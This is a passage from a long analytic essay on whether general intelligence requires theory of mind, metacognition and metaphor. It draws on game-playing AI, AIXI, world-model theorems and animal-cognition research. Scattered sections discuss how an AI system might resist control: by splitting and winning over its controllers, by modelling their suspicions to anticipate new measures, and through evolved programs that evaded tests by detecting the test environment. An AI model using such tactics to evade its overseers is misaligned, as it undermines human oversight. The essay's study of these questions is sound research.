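Cicero needed special training for Diplomacy, but general-purpose language models can now play from a written description of the board. Duffy and colleagues had a range of models play France in 20 games each against six copies of a small model called Devstral. Larger models generally scored higher, with OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 in front. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Devstral won 3 of 10 games as France with the original instructions, and 9 of 10 when the researchers emphatically told it to attack instead of holding its position. It improved without learning anything about other players' minds. All the opponents were language models, so the scores do not show how well these models would negotiate with people.

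Poker results from early 2026 also show that a player can improve without learning to read its opponent. Provost and colleagues had language models play 5,000 hands each against a program with a near-equilibrium strategy. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as many as a player who always folds, while GPT-5.3 lost 16. The models did not seem to consider the range of hands that they or their opponent might hold. In one common situation, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its best hands, so an observant opponent could tell what it had. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 rules written by expert players and selected to fit each situation. Its losses to the same program fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

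Social-deduction games such as Werewolf and Mafia seem to test theory of mind more directly. A few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) states a common view that success in these games requires reasoning about what others believe and intend. However, *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a contest with 944 entries in four games and finds that the Mafia rankings partly rewarded agents for surviving other agents' errors, such as invalid moves, which makes winning weaker evidence of this ability than it looks.

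In ordinary Werewolf, a model can learn to vote against hesitant players because they are often werewolves, which leads to the same choices as careful reasoning about the players' minds. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) therefore adds a Jester, who wants the others to vote him out. Suspicious behaviour may now come from a werewolf trying to hide or a Jester trying to attract votes, so simply voting against hesitant players no longer works.

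### Predicting behaviour and representing beliefs

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as inferring the beliefs and intentions of other players, but it calculated the probability of their moves. One can predict behaviour without representing beliefs, as when a driver expects traffic to slow at five o'clock. On this view, Cicero modelled its opponents without having a theory of mind.

If Cicero and Austria were planning an attack on Turkey, Cicero predicted Turkey's moves from the board and its own messages with Turkey, leaving out the plan that Turkey had not seen. It could then predict that Turkey would leave a border undefended. False-belief tests require much the same kind of prediction. But Cicero could do this because its designers controlled which conversations went into each prediction. It had no separate record of Turkey's belief that the border was safe. With such a record, it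 could also have predicted what Turkey would tell Russia or how Turkey would react to the betrayal. The network may have learned something similar, but accurate predictions of moves cannot establish that.

The distinction matters most when circumstances change. If a Jester joins the game, a model that has learned only that hesitation suggests a werewolf needs new examples. One that represents what each player wants and believes could work out from the rules why a Jester would act suspiciously. With enough examples, the first model might do as well. Representing beliefs therefore clearly helps in unfamiliar situations, but none of these games shows that it is necessary.

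### Working among people

Whether a system needs a theory of mind depends on its environment. It doesn't need one in a two-player zero-sum game if it can compute a strategy close enough to equilibrium. Pluribus succeeded without one in six-player poker, though no theorem guaranteed that it would. When a system interacts with people who can cooperate, it needs at least some knowledge of how people behave, which it can't learn from self-play alone.

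The blogger concedes that resisting control might well require a model of the controllers' thoughts. If the controllers acted as a single opponent with wholly opposed interests, a system that could compute an equilibrium would not need such a model. But real controllers disagree among themselves and may share some of the system's aims. A system could gain by winning some of them over, which makes the contest more like Diplomacy than poker.

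A system meant to work with people must also anticipate what its colleagues will do, including when they lack information that it has, and consider how its words will affect them later. Cicero considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, not their effect on a relationship over the rest of the game. That was good enough for games that lasted about two hours, but a colleague may remember a broken promise for years.

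## What an adapting system must contain: evolved organisms, AIXI and world-model theorems

*Metacognition, metaphor and AGI* leaves open whether an AGI in the control sense would have to model what its controllers are thinking. Researchers who evolve computer programs have seen them adapt to control in a simple way without such a model.

### Organisms that played dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, on how organisms evolve when mutations are frequent. His organisms were short programs that copied themselves, sometimes with random errors. An organism that performed certain tasks ran its code faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations separately from this advantage, so he tried to stop replication rates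 from rising. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They therefore passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. He then randomized the test inputs in the same way as those in the normal environment, which helped but did not stop the rise. Organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survived, it could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking replication rates along each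 lineage and, as the system ran, eliminating any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Nothing in these organisms represented Ofria or his aims. Each one ran a fixed program, and only the population adapted, through mutation and elimination. The population was not an AGI even in the control sense, since Ofria won in the end and could have switched off the computer at any time. But it got around two successive controls without a model of the person who imposed them, so adapting to control does not always require such a model. Lehman and colleagues report a similar case involving GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. When researchers limited how much processor time the evolved programs could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

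Selection has two weaknesses as a way of resisting control. First, it needs many trials, because it can only keep what has already arisen by chance. If one mutant in a million can defeat a new control, a population will need about a million mutants on average to produce one, and the population must survive the failures. Ofria eliminated organisms one at a time and let the rest carry on, but people who feared a system might shut down every copy after its first failed attempt. Second, as Lehman and colleagues point out, selection has no foresight, so a population cannot prepare for a measure it has never encountered.

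A system could avoid risky trials by simulating them. The simulation would have to predict how the controllers would respond, which requires a model of at least their behaviour. How far a system can manage without such a model therefore depends on how many failures it can tolerate.

### AIXI, an agent that considers every computable world

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It does not know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every program that could be generating what it observes. Its choice of action at step k is:

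arg max Σ … max Σ [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] × Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs a history of observations and rewards, including everything AIXI has received so far and one possible future. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present step k to the last step, m. Each Σ to their left adds up the results for all the observations and rewards that might come next, and each max selects the best action at that step. The arg max gives the first action of the best plan. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) describes AIXI as a combination of Ray Solomonoff's account of prediction, which supplies the weights, and the standard theory of rational choice.

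Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80% and the other 20%. With one step remaining, going left earns 0.2 if the shorter program is correct, and going right earns 1 if the longer one is. Either action earns nothing otherwise. Left is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on average and right is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, so AIXI goes right, even though it gives the shorter program the higher probability. With more steps remaining, its choice would also depend on how much each action would reveal about which program is correct.

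AIXI's claim to generality comes from a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal idea is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it, which is at most 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates it. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe can add at most 1/32 to the score, and one that takes 15 bits can add at most 1/32,768. The sum covers every computable environment, including chess, poker and computer simulations of cities.

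No agent scores higher than AIXI on the universal intelligence measure. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as an optimal agent for any computable but unknown environment. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes, though, that AIXI has the top score by definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the measure averages an agent's rewards with the same kind of weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions. Those weights depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI's "twin sister", which makes the same predictions but minimises reward, gets the lowest possible score. The measure therefore reflects what an agent achieves, not how well it understands its world.

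AIXI does not need metaphor to understand anything, because it can examine every possible account of it. People cannot do this, so they use their knowledge of journeys, for example, to make sense of arguments. AIXI's weights favour shorter programs, and a program that uses one routine to describe both journeys and arguments is shorter than one with a separate routine for each. Such a program could be called metaphorical, but AIXI's formula includes no step to search for shared routines, and AIXI would still be optimal in worlds that had none.

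AIXI does not ration its thought either. Its definition ignores the computing resources that calculations use, so it never has to choose between calculations, check its working or decide when to stop. It keeps track of its uncertainty about the world but has no uncertainty about its own reasoning. However, AIXI might model other minds. If its world contained people, the programs that fitted its observations would have to generate those people's behaviour, and the shortest might do so by simulating their thoughts.

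### Why AIXI does not settle the matter

AIXI cannot exist, so it does not refute the claim that an AGI must have metacognition or metaphor. To apply its formula, one must know which programs output the observed history, and some programs run forever without doing so. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify the programs that never stop. Programmers can approximate AIXI, for example by sampling some possible futures, but an approximation has limited computing time and must use it on some futures rather than others.

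AIXI also cannot model itself as part of its world, because all of its hypotheses are computable programs and AIXI is not computable. It therefore cannot represent the machine that performs its calculations as an object that someone could damage or reprogram. This is a serious gap in an agent that is supposed to resist control, because its controllers would try to do that.

Real machines must also choose what to compute. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this choice, which they called metareasoning. They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual decision, minus the utility lost through the time it takes.

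Suppose a program rates move A at 10 and move B at 8. Further analysis of B will raise its rating to 14 or lower it to 2, with equal probability. Without the analysis, the program plays A and gets 10. With it, the program plays B for 14 half the time and A for 10 the other half, an average of 12. The analysis is worth doing if the time it takes reduces the value of the outcome by less than 2. If the analysis could only change B's rating to 9 or 7, it would be worth nothing, because the program would play A either way.

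Working out the value of a computation also takes time. An agent that always calculated whether to calculate would never act, so at some point it must rely on a rule it does not examine. That rule can be very simple. For example, a designer could make a chess engine search every line to the same depth, and the engine would never assess its own thinking.

A system with limited computing power must therefore allocate its effort somehow, but that does not mean it must monitor itself. A fixed rule may work well in one game. Across a wide range of tasks, however, the most useful calculations will vary, and a system that cannot estimate where further thought would help will waste much of its effort. This is a good reason to expect metacognition in an AGI in the breadth sense, but it is not a proof, because a system with enough spare computing power could still succeed despite the waste.

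### The good regulator theorem

Several mathematicians and engineers have tried to prove that a capable system must contain a model of its surroundings. The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). In their setup, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. They measured the regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcomes vary little.

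Suppose that on mild days a greenhouse reaches 20°C if its regulator rests and 25°C if it heats, and that 20°C is already the more common temperature overall. A regulator that tosses a coin on mild days makes the temperatures more varied than one that always rests. In general, the most successful regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It might mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but that would add needless complexity. The simplest of the most successful regulators therefore gives one fixed response to each state.

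Conant and Ashby proved only that a good regulator must have this fixed rule, which they called a model. They concluded that the brain, insofar as it is successful and efficient, must learn by forming models of its environment. But a rule can assign the same response to every state. If a cellar stays at 12°C whatever the weather, the best regulator does nothing, and "always do nothing" would count as a model of the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* adds that low entropy is not the same as success in the ordinary sense, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would also count as a good regulator.

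The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth repairs this by having information arrive in two stages. The regulator is then like a student who reads about a subject, makes notes and later answers exam questions from the notes alone. Suppose she must give the best possible answers from the shortest possible notes, and that whenever two readings would justify different conclusions, some possible question has a different best answer for each. Her notes must then encode the probabilities she assigns to the facts of the subject. If she left any of this out, she would do worse on some question, and if she added anything else, the notes would be longer than necessary. This is a model in a fuller sense, but the result depends on perfect answers and notes of minimal length.

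Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every agent able to keep conditions within some acceptable range. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that update consistently with new information. These beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer, since another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same agent. One could similarly say that Ofria's organisms "believed" they were in the test environment when its inputs arrived, though this would not be a belief about Ofria.

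### The 2025 world-model theorem

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set out to prove otherwise for agents that can reach many different goals. By a world model they mean a set of estimates of the probability that each action, in each state, will lead to each other state. They make four main assumptions:

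- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent accepts goals with up to n steps, including either-or goals such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer", and does not choose its actions at random.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

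Under these assumptions, anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate each probability P with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. The error is at most 0.1 if n is 101 and at most 0.01 if n is 10,001. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails.

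The proof works by offering the agent pairs of bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. It must push ten times, and it can aim either for the door to open at most r times or for it to open more than r times. Each bet requires a different opening action, so the robot's first move reveals its choice. The best choices are:

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better bet |
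|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The robot switches from "more than" to "at most" when r reaches 7, which shows that the door opens about seven times in ten. More pushes give a finer estimate. A less capable robot may choose wrongly when the bets are nearly even, but it can't when one is far more likely to succeed, so its choices still narrow down the probability.

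The world-model requirement does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities of different outcomes. For example, an agent choosing the action most likely to open a door needs to know which action that is, but not how often it works.

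They also tested their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth assumption. But the recovered model's average error shrank as the agent mastered longer goals, at about the rate one would expect from the theorem.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information about its environment, but not that the agent simulates the environment or uses that information to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how an agent uses its model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that we can view even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing a world model.

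### Relaxing the assumptions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. It also shows that either-or goals with only two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent must handle. In the proof for hidden states, the agent has unlimited time, so it can meet the goals by moving at random after its first action. It uses its knowledge only to choose the alternative more likely to succeed. The goals also refer to hidden states, so the agent may achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

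Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is good at everything. Small errors accumulate over long goals. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to succeed at each step will succeed about 37% as often over 100 steps, and less than 1% as often over 500. Lu and colleagues prove that an imperfect agent that considers only the current state cannot meet a fixed guarantee on success if goals can be arbitrarily long. They also show how to test whether an agent's choices contain an accurate estimate of a particular transition, such as logging in to a website. The agent may be completely wrong about transitions that its tasks do not involve.

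This objection limits how much an agent must know, but it doesn't refute the main idea. Richens and colleagues require an agent to succeed only at goals up to a chosen length, and their proof uses a small family of goals within that limit. On either account, an agent that reliably handles many long tasks must have information about the parts of the world that matter to those tasks. This supports the claim that such information is necessary for AGI in the breadth sense. These results don't cover Ofria's population, because its organisms did not pursue a range of multi-step goals on request.

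### A world with people in it

An environment that contains people violates two of the 2025 theorem's assumptions. The agent can't see what people believe, and people learn, so the same action may have different effects next week. Both assumptions could be restored by including every belief in the state description and letting the agent see it. The agent would then need a model of beliefs, but only because beliefs were included in the state description.

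Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, come closer to the problem by studying an agent that faces one of several hidden conditions and must infer which from experience. They prove that if two conditions require different actions in the same visible situation, a nearly optimal agent must have different memories in the two cases, because an agent with identical memories would act identically and be wrong in at least one. Suppose the agent always reaches this situation, loses 1 point for the wrong action, and loses no more than 0.1 points on average in either case. It can then be wrong at most 10% of the time in each. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, its memories in the two cases must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

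Suppose a delivery robot needs a caretaker to open a side door. It should wait if he knows it is coming, and go and find him if he doesn't. The corridor looks the same in both cases, so the robot's memory must differ. (The proof by Yamin and colleagues assumes that the hidden condition stays fixed throughout, so it doesn't cover a caretaker who learns of the delivery halfway through.) But the robot only needs to remember whether someone sent the caretaker a message, and doesn't have to represent what he believes. Similarly, Cicero could predict what an uninformed player would do without a record of that player's beliefs.

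Remembering events becomes less practical as the situation gets more complicated. The caretaker may have misread the message, heard about the delivery from a colleague or forgotten it. His belief affects what he will say, where he will go and whom he will tell. One estimate of what he believes can replace a separate rule for each combination of events and actions. Wentworth's theorem applies if the robot must act optimally with as little memory as possible, and any difference in its evidence about the caretaker's belief can change the best action in some later task. Under those conditions, its memory must encode the probabilities of his possible beliefs. A robot with more memory than it needs could instead keep a record of events and predict his behaviour from that.

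Some researchers make the stronger claim that modelling minds is necessary. *MetaMind* (2026) argues that reliable prediction among several agents requires inferring their hidden goals and beliefs, because the same observed change can have several explanations. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) proposes that machines need "mental world models" to assist people and collaborate with them better. A more cautious proposal in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends adding an explicit model of other agents, because a simple predictor treats their reactions as noise, which makes the world seem unstable. These are reasons to expect such models to help, but they do not rule out a system that predicts people equally well from a long record of what they have seen and done.

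A system that resists control would find such a model most useful when its controllers try something new. To anticipate a measure they haven't used before, it would probably have to work out what they know, what they suspect and what they want to prevent. But none of the theorems proves that it must represent their beliefs to do this.

### What the theorems imply about metacognition and metaphor

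The world-model theorems concern knowledge of the environment, but some of the goals they cover also seem to require self-knowledge. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. A robot with clumsy hands should fetch the engineer more often than a skilful one, so to choose well, a robot needs information about its own reliability. It could get this by treating its hands as part of the environment and learning how often they drop things, which requires no knowledge of its own thinking. If the weakness were in its reasoning, it might need something closer to metacognition, or a learned habit of fetching the engineer for certain faults might be enough.

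The theorems imply nothing about metaphor, because they establish what information an agent must have, not how it acquired or organised that information. Suppose one robot learns how water flows through pipes by trying every valve, and another starts from what it knows about traffic. If they end up making the same choices, the method of Richens and colleagues will recover the same world model from both, though the second robot may have learned much faster. Richens and colleagues stress that accurate models of the real world are extremely hard to learn, so a system with limited time might benefit greatly from using what it knows about one kind of thing to understand another. The theorems do not address learning, so they leave open whether a system could become general without such reuse.

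## What separates people from other animals

People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and they also have metacognition, metaphor and theory of mind. These might occur together only by an accident of human evolution. But if one capacity gives people all these abilities and also makes their thinking flexible, a machine that displayed the abilities might have the same capacity, and therefore general intelligence. The most detailed case for such a capacity comes from psychologists who compare people with other animals.

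### One capacity behind many abilities

Charles Darwin held that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that they differ in kind. Penn and colleagues accept that other animals perceive relations, such as which of two baboons is dominant, but argue that only humans can see that two relations are alike when the things involved look different. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though a nest doesn't look much like a doghouse. To do this, the child must think of roles, such as occupant and home, separately from whatever fills them. Penn and colleagues call this ability relational reinterpretation.

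Analogy depends on this ability almost by definition, and Penn and colleagues say that poetic metaphor depends on analogy. They also connect it with theory of mind, using an example from the psychologist Andrew Whiten to argue that attributing knowledge to others requires an analogy. A chimpanzee might see a rival watch someone put food in a bin, or see the rival hide food there. These events look different, so to treat both as cases in which the rival knows where the food is, the chimpanzee must recognise that they have the same kind of effect on what the rival does next.

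Reasoning about physical causes seems to have a similar limit. In one experiment, chimpanzees used a stick to push food along a transparent tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned, as adults, to push the food away from the trap. When the experimenters turned the tube so that the trap was on top and harmless, the chimpanzees treated it no differently. (Avoiding a harmless trap cost them nothing, so this is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than it may seem.)

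Penn and colleagues find the same limit in so many areas that they doubt people evolved a separate way to overcome it in each one. They propose that language, theory of mind and causal reasoning draw on a single "supermodule", which is necessary but not sufficient for these abilities to develop normally in people. They expect their hypothesis to cover metacognition too, but they do not analyse the evidence on it. The argument for a common cause is therefore much better developed for metaphor and theory of mind than for metacognition.

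Language is the obvious alternative candidate for a common cause of the differences between people and other animals. Penn and colleagues argue against it by citing a man with brain damage who could neither produce nor understand sentences, and who had lost words such as "belief", but who still looked after his family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning and theory of mind. Conversely, some patients with dementia that affects the front of the brain have largely normal language but do poorly on tests of theory of mind or of combining spatial relations. Damage to a shared system would explain why both of these abilities suffer, but so would damage to two separate systems that lie close together.

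In *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996), the archaeologist Steven Mithen argued that earlier humans such as Neanderthals had separate intelligences for social life, toolmaking, and plants and animals, and that modern humans became able to combine them, an ability he calls "cognitive fluidity". One of his examples is an Ice Age ivory figure with a lion's head and a human body, which combines knowledge of animals with knowledge of people. Metaphor also crosses between domains, so it would depend on the same fluidity.

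Mithen's account is about combining domains, whereas the supermodule also works within each one. Carruthers made a proposal similar to Mithen's, and Penn and colleagues object that animals fall short even on narrow problems such as the tube. Mithen can answer that apes never had a specialised intelligence for toolmaking. If so, at least two changes separate people from apes, and fluidity explains only the later one.

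### Replies to "Darwin's mistake"

In responses printed with the paper, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez and the linguist Derek Bickerton both complained that "relational reinterpretation" redescribes the difference between people and animals without explaining it. Penn and colleagues do describe a possible mechanism, a computer model called LISA in which an extra layer keeps roles separate from the things that fill them, but Bermúdez objected that the model does not explain why animals lack this layer.

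The psychologists Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie agreed that relational thinking sets people apart, but argued that it needs a symbol system such as language to become usable. They cited an experiment in which five chimpanzees had to match pairs of objects by whether the objects in each pair were the same or different. Only the four that had already learned symbols for numbers or for "same" and "different" succeeded. Three-year-old children choose at random on this kind of task, but do much better when the experimenter gives them a word such as "double". Gentner and Christie think words are most useful for acquiring relational concepts, which the man who had lost his language had presumably done before his injury. Penn and colleagues, however, cite three orangutans and a gorilla that passed a matching test without symbol training.

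Experience may therefore account for part of the gap. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might develop more advanced relational thought if researchers gave them the experiences that lead to it in children. Louis Herman and colleagues reported that dolphins with years of varied training could combine commands they had learned separately. When two dolphins received the signs for "together" and "invent something", they performed the same self-chosen action nearly in unison. One pair produced 79 different actions, 23 of them new. This coordination is impressive, but combining two instructions differs from noticing that two relations are alike.

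*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the apparent gap between people and other animals to the extinction of our closest relatives, and calls it premature to attribute the whole difference to one trait. If Neanderthals had survived, we could check whether the abilities occur together, because Neanderthals might have had some and not others.

### Matching relations

In a relational matching test, an animal that sees the pair of pictures AA must choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF must choose GH over JJ. The correct pair shares no pictures with the sample, so the animal cannot find it by looking for a familiar picture.

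Penn and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues, who gave a version of this test to two baboons and two people. Each display contained 16 icons, either all alike or all different. Both species learned the task and could do it with new icons. The experimenters then reduced the sample to two icons, which made almost no difference to the people. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but did no better than chance when they were different.

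The simpler explanation is that the baboons were judging how varied each display looked. Measured as entropy, the variety is 0 for any number of identical icons and log<sub>2</sub> n for n different icons, which is 4 for 16 icons and 1 for two. An animal that relies on variety will therefore find it much harder to tell two different icons from two identical ones than to tell 16 different icons from 16 identical ones. Someone with the concept "different" doesn't have this trouble, because they only need to judge whether the two icons differ.

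Other animals have succeeded with only two items. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows did this without being trained on relational matching. Penn and colleagues had already argued that success on such a test cannot show that an animal grasps analogy, because the animal could follow the rule "if the sample has low variety, choose the display with low variety". With two items, this rule leads to the same choices as the concept of sameness.

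A harder test uses relations that do not depend on appearance. A chimpanzee called Sarah reportedly judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin is to a tin opener. Nobody has replicated this result. In later tests with geometric shapes, she counted how many features changed within each pair, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill.

### Declining a test

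Researchers often study metacognition in animals by letting them decline a test. Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, had rats judge whether a sound was short or long. According to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*, short sounds lasted 2 to 3.6 seconds and long ones 4.4 to 8 seconds. The rats received a large food reward for a correct answer, a small one for declining, and nothing for a wrong answer. In a third of the trials, they could not decline.

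An animal that knows when it is unsure should decline hard tests more often than easy ones. It should also do worst on hard tests it cannot decline. Crystal (2019) writes that the rats' results supported both predictions. But a critical post, published on a blog as *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022) and on the forum LessWrong as *metacognition in the rat*, points out that five of the eight rats never declined the easiest or the hardest tests:

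| Rats | Easy tests declined | Hard tests declined |
|---|---|---|
| Five rats | 0% | 0% |
| One rat | 0% | 15% |
| One rat | 40% | 70% |
| One rat | 20% | 45% |

The post also offers an explanation without metacognition. A rat could learn three responses to sounds: one lever for short, another for long, and "decline" for medium. Suppose a 4.4-second sound seems long to a rat half the time and medium the other half. When it seems long, the rat answers correctly 90% of the time. When it seems medium and the rat can't decline, it guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy will then be 90% on the tests it chooses and 70% on those it must take. This produces both predicted results, even though the rat has judged only the sound, not its own knowledge.

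Tests of memory are harder to explain in this way. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment in which Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from others. The monkeys could decline some of the tests, and they declined more after long delays. When they had to take the test, their accuracy fell as the delay grew, but when they could choose, they stayed accurate after long delays. A monkey following the rule "decline after a long wait" would do no better on the long-delay tests it accepted than on those it had to take. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys also tend to decline when the experimenters have shown them no picture to remember.

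Hampton (2019) concludes that some of this behaviour seems to rest on introspection. *Submetacognition*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, defends a simpler explanation. It extends psychologist Cecilia Heyes's argument that an ape can deceive a rival by tracking where the rival is looking, without representing the rival's thoughts. Similarly, an animal could guide its actions by tracking its own behaviour. For example, a monkey might decline a test because it had looked away while the picture was shown. To test this, researchers would need to check whether such behaviour predicts the monkey's choices as well as its memory does.

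According to the abstract, people also work out what they think by observing what they do. Carruthers similarly holds that people learn what they believe by interpreting themselves. If this is right, the simpler explanation does not show that animals lack something people have. The abstract instead distinguishes people from other animals by the changes people make to their environment.

### Pointing for someone who doesn't know

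Researchers have long disagreed about theory of mind in animals. *Crossing the Rubicon* notes that in 2008, the year "Darwin's mistake" was published, two other researchers concluded that chimpanzees understand what others see, know and want to achieve, but not what others believe.

In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested whether apes recognise ignorance in others. A bonobo watched one experimenter hide food under one of three cups while a second sat behind a barrier that either had a window or blocked the view. The barrier was then removed, and the second experimenter waited ten seconds before choosing a cup. If the choice was right, the bonobo received the food. Three bonobos each completed 24 trials with each type of barrier.

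The three bonobos pointed faster and more often when the experimenter had not seen the hiding place. When the experimenter had seen it, the odds of pointing were 0.29 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). For example, a bonobo that pointed in 80% of trials when the experimenter had not seen the hiding place would point in about 54% when the experimenter had. One of the three also took part in a control experiment, in which he pointed less when nobody was there to help. The sample is small, and a researcher quoted by Michigan Public (2025) said that "at least two of three" bonobos showed the effect.

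Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suggests that rewards could explain the pointing. Practice trials had taught the bonobos that an experimenter who saw where the food was hidden would find it without help. When the barrier blocked the experimenter's view, a bonobo that did not point got the food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no evidence of learning, but this does not rule out habits that the bonobos had formed in practice or in earlier dealings with people. In a previous study by Tauzin and colleagues, with more apes and an unfamiliar situation, the apes did not adjust their pointing to what their partner knew. Human infants did adjust their pointing in a similar study.

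Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, imagine a prisoner who sees a stranger walk past a key. The prisoner would point to it without any idea of what the stranger knows. Likewise, the bonobos might have recognised when the experimenter knew the answer but formed no idea of the experimenter's mind in the other trials. They propose testing whether apes are surprised when someone who doesn't know where food is hidden finds it on the first try among 50 hiding places, because only an animal that represents ignorance would expect that person to fail.

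In their *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye concede that their experiment cannot rule this out. They still favour their own reading because other studies suggest that apes can track false beliefs. In a 2016 study, Krupenye and colleagues tracked apes' gaze as they watched films, and found that the apes anticipated a person searching where he wrongly believed an object to be. A critic can reply that the apes were applying a rule that people search where they last saw something. As with Cicero's predictions in Diplomacy, correctly predicting behaviour does not show whether the prediction came from a representation of belief.

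### What the comparison can establish

If the generous readings of the evidence are right, monkeys monitor their memories and apes recognise ignorance. Neither ability would then be sufficient for human-like general intelligence, because monkeys and apes lack it. The evidence is strongest for metacognition in monkeys and weakest for analogy. Someone who thinks these abilities are sufficient could reasonably reply that animals have them only in a limited form, but would then have to specify how much of an ability is enough, and machines would have to meet the same standard.

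If the sceptical readings are right, the abilities and human generality occur together in only one species. This fits three theories: that a capacity for relational thought produces both, that language produces both, or that general intelligence came first and made analogy and theory of mind possible. An ability that only people have is not necessarily one that an AGI needs. People are also the only animals that light fires, for example, but an AGI would not have to be able to light one. Comparing people with each other provides many more cases than comparing species, though correlations have their own problems.

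Even a proven common cause in people would not necessarily apply to machines. The measles virus causes both a rash and a fever, so a measles rash is good evidence of a fever, but a nettle rash is not, because it has a different cause. The baboons passed Fagot's test with 16 icons, apparently by a different method from the people, which showed only when the experimenters changed the number of icons. Researchers who give false-belief tests to language models face the same difficulty. A pass supports the common-cause argument only if the machine passes for the same reason people do, and varying the test is one way to check this.

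## False-belief tests for language models

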